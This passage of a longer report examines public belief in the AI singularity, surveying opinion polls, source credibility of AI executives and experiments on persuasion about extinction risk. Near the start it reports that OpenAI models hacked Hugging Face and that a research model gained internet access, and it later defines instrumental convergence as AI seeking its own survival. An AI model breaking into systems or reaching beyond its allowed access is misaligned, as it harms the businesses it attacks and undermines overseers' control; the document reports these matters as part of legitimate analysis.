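Whether a slowdown would help the leader depends on its design. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If every company slows to half speed, the rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's current position, and the leader keeps the best product for longer. If the rule caps only the most capable models, the rival continues at full speed and catches up. Amodei says he favours the second type of rule. A reader could judge his sincerity by whether the eventual proposals have that effect. Axios reported in August that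 Anthropic asks job applicants about putting its mission ahead of its future share price, but that question shows very little, because any applicant can guess the right answer.

After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Pauses leave expensive computers idle and give competitors time, so a company that thought the danger imaginary would have reason to avoid them. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another business when it first paused, and a company might stop work after that to limit its legal and political trouble. The pauses show that OpenAI took a demonstrated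 fault in existing models seriously, but they are not evidence about Altman's singularity, which he was calling "awesome for the world" at about the time of the first pause.

### Expertise and interest in the same few companies

Psychologists use the term "source credibility" for an audience's willingness to believe a speaker, and usually divide it into perceived expertise and perceived honesty. A speaker can have much of one and little of the other. A car dealer, for example, knows more about a used car than the buyer does but also has more reason to mislead. The buyer can hire an independent mechanic, who knows as much as the dealer but has no stake in the sale.

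Few independent experts can inspect the most advanced AI. Training such models takes money that universities do not have, and the leading companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so often only employees have seen what those models can do. When Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems, Giansiracusa replied that this showed a helpful tool and not "a great leap". He may be right, but he was interpreting the company's own figure. Bender complains in Prospect that journalists treat people inside the industry credulously and put its critics in a "sceptics box". She argues that access to the machines is only one kind of expertise. An economist may know more than an AI engineer about jobs, and a historian more about how people have adopted earlier inventions.

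Coxon's case shows how hard it is to have expertise without a personal stake. He was credible because he had worked on the models, but two companies had paid him to do so, partly in shares. Critics outside the companies also have interests, since a writer known for doubting AI would lose face if it succeeded. Pollsters ask whether the public trusts AI leaders, but respondents may be thinking of either the leaders' expertise or their stake in AI.

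A reader can still ask how likely a speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false. Marcus traces Musk's talk of the singularity back to 2017. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Musk would announce the singularity if it had arrived and an 80 percent chance that he would announce it if it hadn't. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that it had arrived should raise that to about 11 percent after hearing him. A statement against the speaker's interest, such as Coxon's, is stronger evidence of what the speaker believes, but a listener must still judge how much the speaker could know about the end of the decade.

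The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan come closest to the independent mechanic. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and access to staff, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked. Altman promised a similar arrangement at OpenAI. Such evaluators could check whether AI is speeding up its own development without having a financial stake in the answer, though they would work in the company's offices at its invitation.

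## What opinion polls show

Pollsters have asked people whether they have heard of the singularity, whether they think machines will surpass human beings, when they expect this to happen, whether they fear it, and whether they trust those who predict it. These are separate questions, since someone can fear a superior machine without expecting one, or expect one without having heard the word "singularity".

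Polls rarely use the word "singularity". Pollsters usually ask about AGI, superintelligence or human extinction, so most figures are only a rough guide to opinion on the singularity. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the research institute GovAI, lists the varied and shifting meaning of "AI" among the main difficulties in studying public opinion on the technology.

### Who has heard of the singularity

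The most direct measurement comes from Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), an online survey of 2,203 American adults in April 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. The pollsters defined AI singularity as the point at which AGI "exceeds human intelligence" and asked how much people had seen, read or heard about it. Twelve percent answered "a lot", 29 percent "some", 27 percent "not much" and 32 percent "nothing at all". Men were four times as likely as women to say "a lot". AGI was better known, with 59 percent answering at least "some".

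These figures probably overstate what people knew. Respondents read the definition before answering, so anyone who had seen a film about an intelligent computer could reasonably say "some", and nobody asked them to explain the idea. People are modest about their knowledge when a survey gives them the option. M.I.S Trend's *SOPHIA 2020* (2020), a Swiss survey, found that two-thirds of the public claimed to know what AI was, but nearly all of them chose a qualified answer.

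Morning Consult's definition of the singularity is less complete than the ones advocates use. It leaves out accelerating technological progress, the limit on how far ahead people can predict, and machines that design better machines.

The same poll asked whether existing AI tools were capable of "achieving AI singularity". Sixteen percent said yes, definitely, and 45 percent yes, probably. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reported the result. But the question had no "don't know" option, although about a third of the respondents had just said they had heard nothing about the subject. Of those polled, 1,347 answered yes but only 907 had heard "a lot" or "some" about it, so at least 440 of the yes answers, about a third, came from people who had heard little or nothing.

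The introduction to the question may have raised the figure further. It told respondents that some technology companies had claimed signs of AGI in their products, and that well-known people, including Elon Musk, had called for a pause. Respondents with no opinion could easily have concluded that informed people took the possibility seriously.

### Whether machines will surpass people, and when

A Swiss survey offers a better measure of belief. Latzer, Festic and colleagues (2025), in *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*, asked 1,078 internet users aged 14 and over whether there would one day be general-purpose AI "superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life". Forty-five percent agreed, 28 percent disagreed and 27 percent didn't know. The researchers call this AGI, but their wording is closer to what Bostrom and Chalmers mean by superintelligence.

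Only a little over a quarter of Swiss internet users rejected the central prediction that machines will surpass human beings. Those who mock the singularity as a nerds' rapture therefore cannot claim to speak for most lay people, at least on this question. Opinion in the United States seems similar. According to Android Central, most of the 1,770 adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo in October 2025 thought AI would surpass ordinary people's abilities.

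The Swiss researchers asked those who agreed when such a machine would arrive. Fifty-nine percent said within five years and another 25 percent said in six to ten. Of everyone surveyed, about 27 percent expected it by 2030 and 38 percent by 2035. Past forecasters tended to put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, but these lay believers expected something stronger much sooner. Many had used chatbots by then and may have thought the machine was nearly finished.

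Latzer and colleagues treat the expectation of AGI as one sign of transhumanism, and it was by far the most common. Only 19 percent thought people could use technology to go well beyond what biological evolution had achieved, and 8 percent thought technology could solve almost all of society's problems. Thirteen percent believed that devices people wear or implant to improve themselves could make lives significantly longer, down from 20 percent in 2023, and 10 percent wanted to use such devices. Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which people merge with their machines and live much longer, therefore has few supporters in Switzerland, while the version that involves only machines has many.

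It is doubtful that the expectation of AGI belongs on a list of transhumanist beliefs. The other items are hopes, but a person can expect a superior machine and dread it.

Neither Morning Consult nor Latzer and colleagues asked about an intelligence explosion. A respondent who agrees that AI will be superior to people may picture one excellent product that does not keep improving. Belief in a singularity requires belief in superior machines, but the share of the public who believe in a singularity could be much smaller than the share who believe in superior machines.

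### Fear without belief

The Swiss survey also asked everyone, including those who didn't expect a superior AI, what its effect on humanity would be if it existed. Sixty percent said negative, 24 percent neutral and 17 percent positive. The share who said negative was larger than the share who expected such an AI, so at least 15 percent of the sample thought one would be harmful but had not said they expected one.

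Regular users of AI show even more clearly that fear is not a reliable measure of belief. They were more likely than other people to expect a superior machine (55 percent against 38 percent) but less likely to expect harm from it (49 percent against 71 percent).

Polls about fear of AI predate ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) includes an early poll in which 44 percent of Americans were worried about AI as an existential threat and 55 percent were not. In an April 2023 Morning Consult poll, more than three in five respondents were concerned about such a threat. The two polls were worded differently, which may explain part of the rise.

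In a survey in Switzerland in the spring of 2020, M.I.S Trend asked 1,245 members of the public and 327 opinion leaders from business, government, science, education, culture and politics whether they feared the emergence of an artificial superintelligence and robots taking power over humans. Among the public, 11 percent feared this very much and 37 percent a little, compared with 2 percent and 23 percent of the opinion leaders. The question combined two ideas, so someone who feared superintelligence in the hands of a dictator, but not robots, could not answer it accurately.

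Morning Consult asked separately how concerned people were about AI reaching AGI, reaching singularity, acting independently of human input and becoming able to feel. These are very different events, and a machine that can feel need not be clever or dangerous. Yet between 56 and 63 percent of people were concerned about each one. This suggests that many people don't distinguish between these ideas, and respondents were probably expressing a general unease about AI.

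### The American polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, the London firm Public First polled Americans for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by presidential vote, and a Turkish newspaper report, Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, adds what the same people thought of the executives' warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents a YouGov survey, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers one by Reuters and Ipsos. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

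| Poll | Date and sample of US adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 online | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Politico/Public First | Same poll | AI executives' warnings that AI could destroy humanity | About half: they mean it. 26%: marketing |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worry about this, and more worry about people misusing AI |
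| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 online | Whether AI companies do enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they do not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, national | Future AI as a potential threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
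| AP-NORC | Published 8 October, national | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

None of these questions mentions the singularity. They are indirect measures of opinion about its worst outcome, its speed, or the character of those who predict it. Even people answering the questions about human survival could be imagining a war or an engineered disease caused by AI, rather than a superior machine. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own, which is closer to what the advocates warn about.

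September's warnings reached most of the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. It is less clear whether the warnings changed many minds. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent. With a sample of 1,277 people, the margin of error is almost three points, so the rise may be due to chance.

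Democrats and Republicans differed less over the risk of extinction than over what to do about it. Seventeen percent of both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's voters put the risk in the highest category, but 58 percent of her voters and 44 percent of his wanted a pause in AI development. The AP-NORC poll showed a similar split, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast.

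All of these polls are American. The 2025 Swiss survey came before the events of 2026, so it can't show whether people elsewhere reacted the same way.

### How the question shapes the answer

Most reports led with Politico's figure of 63 percent, which combines people who saw an almost certain, significant or moderate risk. They could just as accurately have reported that 37 percent saw more than a moderate risk. The pollsters attached no numbers to the categories, so one person's "moderate" may be a 2 percent chance and another's 40 percent. Someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade could have chosen either "moderate" or "significant".

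Journalists then changed the meaning further. The Blaze describes the top category as people who believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", while Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes people almost certain that it "could". Someone can be sure that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarises the result as two-thirds of respondents warning of a moderate risk, although only 26 percent chose that answer. The progressive site Common Dreams reported the same result as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but the question was about the size of a risk, so some of the 63 percent may have given a calm estimate.

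In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Concern depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is, so the 73 percent includes people who expect a catastrophe and people who think it unlikely but too serious to ignore.

The number of options in a poll also matters. Politico gave respondents two main choices on AI development, and 48 percent chose a pause while 31 percent wanted development to go on. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac published results for a question with four options. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Many of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll probably wanted something milder. According to Cumhuriyet,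 the pause option also included the opinion that AI was already good enough, so it may have attracted people who were content with the AI they had.

A "don't know" option can create a difference between groups or hide one. Morning Consult claims that more interaction with AI leads to more concern. In its poll, 69 percent of weekly AI users were concerned about a singularity, compared with 55 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. But 22 percent of the non-users had no opinion, compared with 6 percent of the weekly users. Among people with an opinion, 73 percent of weekly users and 70 percent of non-users were concerned, so the groups differed mainly in how many people had an opinion.

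People also answer differently when the question does not suggest an answer. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected the fears of 330 people, chosen to match the American population, in their own words. Lost jobs came up 144 times. AI becoming uncontrollable came up 49 times, so at most 15 percent of participants mentioned it, and AI gaining consciousness came up 19 times. In the AP-NORC poll, the interviewers named each goal, and about eight in ten people said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. The events of 2026 may explain part of the difference, but a prompt can also make people think of a danger they otherwise would not have.

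Ron Theusch, a lorry driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press in an interview about its poll that his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. A poll on extinction would probably count him as concerned, but it would not show that he worries more about jobs. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes a study in which most people also worried more about immediate risks than about a future threat to humanity.

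M.I.S Trend's Swiss survey let people name three risks of AI, in order, from five answers: data protection, misinterpretation by machines, lost jobs, AI surpassing human intelligence, and "others". Among the public, 41 percent included AI surpassing human intelligence, and 12 percent put it first. If they had chosen at random, 60 percent would have included it. Nearly half of the same public had said they feared superintelligence at least a little, but most of those people feared something else more.

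Reader polls are the least reliable, because readers choose whether to take part. In September 2025 the website Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to reach the singularity. Its article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 1,787 answered. Forty-six percent wanted to stop AI development immediately, 30 percent wanted to delay it until there were safeguards, and 9 percent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Five percent said the matter was unimportant because the singularity would never happen.

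Although this is one of the few polls to use the word "singularity", its 5 percent figure does not measure how common sceptics are, because the voters selected themselves. People who think the singularity is nonsense have little reason to click on an article about it, while frightened readers have a strong reason. Suppose 20 percent of a site's readers want to stop AI and are three times as likely as the others to vote. For every 100 readers, those 20 would count as much as 60 against the other 80, so the poll would show 43 percent in favour of stopping. More votes would not correct the error, because the new voters would select themselves in the same way.

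The choices also forced a reader who thought the singularity impossible but wanted to stop AI, perhaps because of lost jobs, to express only one of those opinions. The Swiss researchers avoided this by asking first whether a superior AI would come and then whether it would do harm.

### Fearing the outcome and distrusting the messenger

In Quinnipiac's poll of Americans, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 percent were concerned about the danger to human survival that some of those leaders warn of. The two figures add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of respondents must have held both views.

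People can fear AI and still distrust the companies that make it. They also learn about AI from films, their own use of it and news of hacked companies, and distrust can itself be a reason for fear. The leaders of AI companies warn that their product could kill everyone but keep building it, which gives people reason to distrust them even if the warning is true.

Politico's poll supports this reading. About half of its respondents thought the executives meant their warnings, and only 26 percent called them marketing. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 24 percent had a lot of or some trust in those leaders. If both samples represent the same public, roughly a quarter of Americans think AI executives are sincere and still don't trust them. The charge that the warnings are marketing, made by critics such as Huang, is a minority view even among people who distrust the industry.

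Questions about trust are often too vague to show what people doubt. A respondent with no trust in AI leaders may think that they lie, that they are honest but reckless, or that they will keep the profits. The Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that people suspect recklessness, since 73 percent worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests that they also suspect greed. It covers a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May, in which large majorities thought that AI companies encouraged AI use to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine, so some respondents saw both good and bad motives in the same companies.

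YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent ticked "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". The 38 percent can't be read as the share who reject the singularity, because a sceptic may instead doubt that AI works, that it will do any good, or that its makers are honest.

The Swiss opinion leaders of 2020 were about half as likely as the public to fear superintelligence, but they trusted the technology industry even less than the public did. An opinion leader could easily think superintelligence was a fantasy and still distrust Facebook. Swissinfo's *Most Swiss distrust Big Tech when it comes to artificial intelligence* puts distrust of the heads of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft at 86 percent among the opinion leaders and 72 percent among the public. The question was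 more precise than Quinnipiac's because it asked whether people trusted these heads to act in society's interest as AI develops.

In the same survey, nearly two-thirds of the public and 85 percent of the opinion leaders trusted scientists to act in society's interest on AI. Pollsters have concentrated on company heads, who are only some of the advocates, so there is little evidence of how far people would believe a philosopher such as Bostrom or an author such as Kurzweil. The survey does show that an advocate has much to gain from being seen as a scientist rather than a businessman.

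## Why people find the claim hard or easy to believe

Polls show how many people expect machines to surpass humans, but not why people differ. Some researchers look for the reasons by surveying people to see which answers go together. This can't reveal what causes what, since belief may lead people to read about a subject as easily as reading leads to belief. Others run experiments that assign people different texts at random, so a clear difference between the groups must come from the texts. Several popular explanations for doubt about the singularity have only survey evidence behind them, or none.

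### Hearing the arguments

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He made his case for about thirteen minutes, spent another thirty-five discussing it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections, and then took questions. People in the audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. It asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 people, about half of those present.

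The audience had chosen to come, and its views were unusual before anyone spoke. Its median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. Ninety-three percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

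Afterwards the median answer was between 60 and 80 percent, and the mean had risen from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 did not change them. People who had known less about the arguments changed their estimates more.

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
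| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The nine near-newcomers who changed their minds went up by 20 points on average, which is one step in the middle of the survey's scale. (One more person had heard nothing at all.) Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but skilled persuasion also makes people more confident, whether or not the claim is true. They suggest that the experts may have given more weight to objections, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values better. Only two experts moved, though, so their shift may be chance.

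The event is weak evidence that the talk itself changed people's estimates. Nobody surveyed a similar audience at a different talk, and some people may have felt obliged to the speaker to give a higher estimate. Both authors were on stage, and one had written the book. The survey also ended that evening, so it can't show whether the new estimates lasted.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning and collected 111 responses. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The least concerned people were the least familiar with the ideas. Sixty-three percent knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the theory that advanced AI will seek things such as its own survival whatever its goals. Fifteen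 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field concludes that much scepticism among experts may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. If he is right, advocates mainly need to explain themselves better. But his figures would look the same if people who were already worried sought out the research and everyone else ignored it. People who know what a rising sign is are surely more likely to believe in astrology, but not knowing the term doesn't explain why other people disbelieve it. About a tenth of Field's respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship where he was working. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many of them probably chose that work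 because they were worried.

The link is also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Some doubters already knew the argument and had rejected it. One complained that a passage extrapolating from computing power sounded like Kurzweil's books.

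That passage was part of a small experiment within the survey. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the problem of controlling AI, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. If ignorance were the main obstacle to belief, Russell's text should have changed opinions clearly more than the *Wired* article did. But a few minutes' reading may be too little to change people's minds, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

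A much larger experiment did find an effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three studies in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. On a five-point scale, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 in one study and 0.25 in another. Reading such warnings can therefore increase belief in them, at least for a few minutes.

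People unfamiliar with AI don't always dismiss the claim, however. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a pilot survey in which members of the American public put the chance of such intelligence at 44 percent by 2027 and 62 percent by 2037, which was earlier than AI experts expected. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes, grouped by their expectations. Forty-seven percent were optimists, 42 percent were ambivalent and expected both gains and harms, and 11 percent were sceptics who expected little of either. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics.

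The Swedish optimists and the ambivalent group did not differ in how well informed they thought they were. Yet about 65 percent of the ambivalent group expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control, compared with 11 percent of the optimists. People who thought themselves well informed were more likely to expect AI to matter, but no more likely to expect it to escape human control. This too is only a correlation, and people may misjudge how much they know.

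### Films and science fiction

Critics often suppose that films make people believe in the singularity. Advocates, who complain that critics argue against film plots, suppose that films make people dismiss it. Films could have both effects, on different people.

The best evidence on why people dismiss the claim comes from asking them. In 2023 researchers asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups the reasons given by the 31 percent who disagreed. Of these, 36 percent thought other problems mattered more, 23 percent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22 percent said it was not yet a threat. Only 2.9 percent, about ten people, mentioned science fiction.

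That gives little support to a favourite explanation, but it does not rule it out. People don't always know what has shaped their opinions, and someone who finds the idea silly because it reminds them of a film may sincerely answer that climate change is more urgent. The question also invited comparisons by naming two other dangers.

Specialists blame science fiction films more than people who doubt the singularity do. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts traced the dominant stories about AI to Hollywood and science fiction, and said these stories distract the public from what the technology can do now. The interviews record only the experts' opinion of the public, so they do not show the public's own reasons for believing or doubting the claim.

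A tendency to see minds in machines may matter more than any particular film. Pauketat and Ladak found in *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* that people's politics and their tendency to attribute minds or human traits to things predicted how likely they thought various futures with sentient AI were. This tendency could come from films, or it could make people enjoy them. To find out, researchers would have to show some people a film about intelligent machines and others a different film, then ask both groups whether they expect a singularity. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

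### A date that is near or far

People find it easy to dismiss a distant event. Many of the American doubters said that AI could not cause extinction yet, and seemed to think this settled the matter. One remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". This person saw the advocates' record as a reason for doubt.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a closer date makes people more concerned about AI, as it should if they doubt the claim because it seems distant. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three were told that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group was given no date. According to the abstract reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the shorter timelines generally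 did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three messages did raise concern about unemployment.

In Menon and Zhang's 2024 survey about AI and jobs, only the group given a forecast of 2060 was significantly more worried than the control group. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' tentative explanation that a date 36 years away seemed more credible than imminent upheaval. If so, advocates who name a near date to create urgency may lose as much credibility as they gain attention. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, though, and because the forecasts concerned jobs, the result applies to the singularity only by analogy. The date 2026 may also have sounded more far-fetched in 2024 than a similarly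 close date would today.

### Misjudging growth

Some writers attribute scepticism to a poor understanding of compound growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that people tend to expect change to be linear, and that they may be making the same mistake about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, list this bias among the reasons why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public.

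Suppose AI can complete programming tasks that take a person one hour, up from half an hour seven months ago, and that this limit keeps doubling every seven months, the rate *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses. Someone who assumes linear growth would instead expect the limit to rise by half an hour every seven months.

| Months from now | Straight-line guess | Doubling every seven months |
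|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 14 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 21 | 2.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 35 | 3.5 hours | 32 hours |
| 70 | 6 hours | 1,024 hours |

A straight-line guess is only half an hour short after seven months, which most people would not notice. After nearly six years, someone guessing this way would expect a machine that can do most of a day's work, while doubling gives one that can do about six months' work.

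People also underestimate exponential growth in epidemics. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) asked people in many countries to predict later COVID-19 figures from early ones, and participants tended to guess too low. Those who saw the early data as plain numbers made smaller errors than those who saw a graph. Because this was an experiment, the difference can be attributed to the format. The result is relevant to anyone who, like Kurzweil, argues mainly from charts.

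Expecting slower growth in AI is a mistake only if the doubling continues. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the best-known data on AI capabilities and calculated that growth had already passed its fastest point. AI's breakthroughs later that year make an early levelling-off look less likely, but someone who expects one is disagreeing about the ceiling rather than miscalculating exponential growth.

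The bias also doesn't match the survey results. If people could not imagine compound growth, they should expect superior machines much later than experts do, but the American pilot survey found the reverse, and most of the Swiss who believed in a superior AI expected it within five years. The bias might still explain some people's doubts. Testing that would require an experiment that corrected people's arithmetic about AI growth and then asked whether they expected a singularity, and nobody seems to have run one.

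### Religion and feelings about AI

Critics who compare the singularity with the Christian end of the world might expect religious people to find the idea familiar, or to reject it as a rival. The evidence for either guess is only indirect. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* People who thought that the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater danger in global risks and supported more extreme action against them. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention.

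On this evidence, it matters who a person thinks will end the world. Someone who expects God to do it has less reason to fear that engineers will. But these are correlations, and unregulated AI was only one example in one of five categories of risk. PsyPost explains that the researchers randomly assigned each participant one category, so only about 280 people would have answered about technology. The categories also covered threats rather than the arrival of superior machines.

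Religious faith may affect belief in the singularity, but learning about AI may also weaken faith. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three recent advances, either in AI or in other sciences, and reading about AI reduced religious conviction. If learning about AI has this effect, a survey in which believers in the singularity were less religious would not show that faith stops people from believing in it.

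*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked 159 Americans, recruited through the research website Prolific, about the singularity by name. Its definition, unlike Morning Consult's, included machines that improve themselves. Respondents who were more religious tended to expect worse consequences, with a correlation of 0.21. With so few respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.35. The researchers also compared many pairs of answers, and one or two weak correlations will usually appear by chance.

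The study's main result was that people who viewed AI favourably also felt better about the singularity (a correlation of 0.57), expected more good from it (0.58) and feared it less (−0.30). In the fitted model, feelings about the singularity shape the consequences people expect, which in turn shape their attitudes to AI. Because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, the data cannot show whether the influence runs in that direction. Someone who likes using a chatbot may well decide for that reason that the singularity sounds pleasant.

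The sample also limits the study. Forty-five percent of the participants were not religious at all, 56 percent leaned to the left, and all had completed at least 30 earlier Prolific studies without a rejection, so they were at ease with computers. The researchers' model showed no significant direct link between fear of the singularity and attitudes towards AI, which they thought might mean that public resistance to AI was fairly low. Most people in the American polls of autumn 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, which suggests otherwise.

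Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues measured how people feel about a singularity, not whether they think one will happen, so their figures don't show whether warm feelings about AI make the prediction easier to believe. The polls give some reason to think they do, since Swiss respondents who used AI regularly were more likely to expect a superior machine and less likely to fear it, although people who use AI don't necessarily like it.

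### Who is speaking

Americans rate AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt that AI scientists are prudent, according to research from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Source credibility would predict that the same statement becomes more or less believable depending on who makes it, but the survey measured reputations and does not show this effect.

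Field's experiment comes close to testing this, since his passages had different authors. Respondents found the passage by Russell, the most eminent specialist of the four, the most plausible and convincing. But the passages also differed in content and style, and the differences in ratings were not statistically significant, so the results don't show whether readers were responding to Russell's reputation or to what he wrote.

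*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment that could help show whether people's belief in AI risks depends on who describes them. In April 2026, 635 adults read about either visible or invisible AI risks from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. They then rated the information's credibility and their own fear of AI. The published description of the data gives no results. With twelve groups of about 53 people each, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between sources.

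The common belief that the singularity would be easier to accept from a professor than from a company head is still a guess. An experimenter could test it by attributing one prediction to several people, including Kurzweil, and asking readers how likely they think it is.

### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their headlines to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. If that complaint were right, people who had just read about extinction should have cared less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than people in the control group.

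Headlines about extinction did not consistently lower people's ratings of AI's immediate harms. In the first study, they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms, by 0.18 on a five-point scale. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the complaint, but the result fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest study, with 4,800 people, used the same ten-point scale and found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance.

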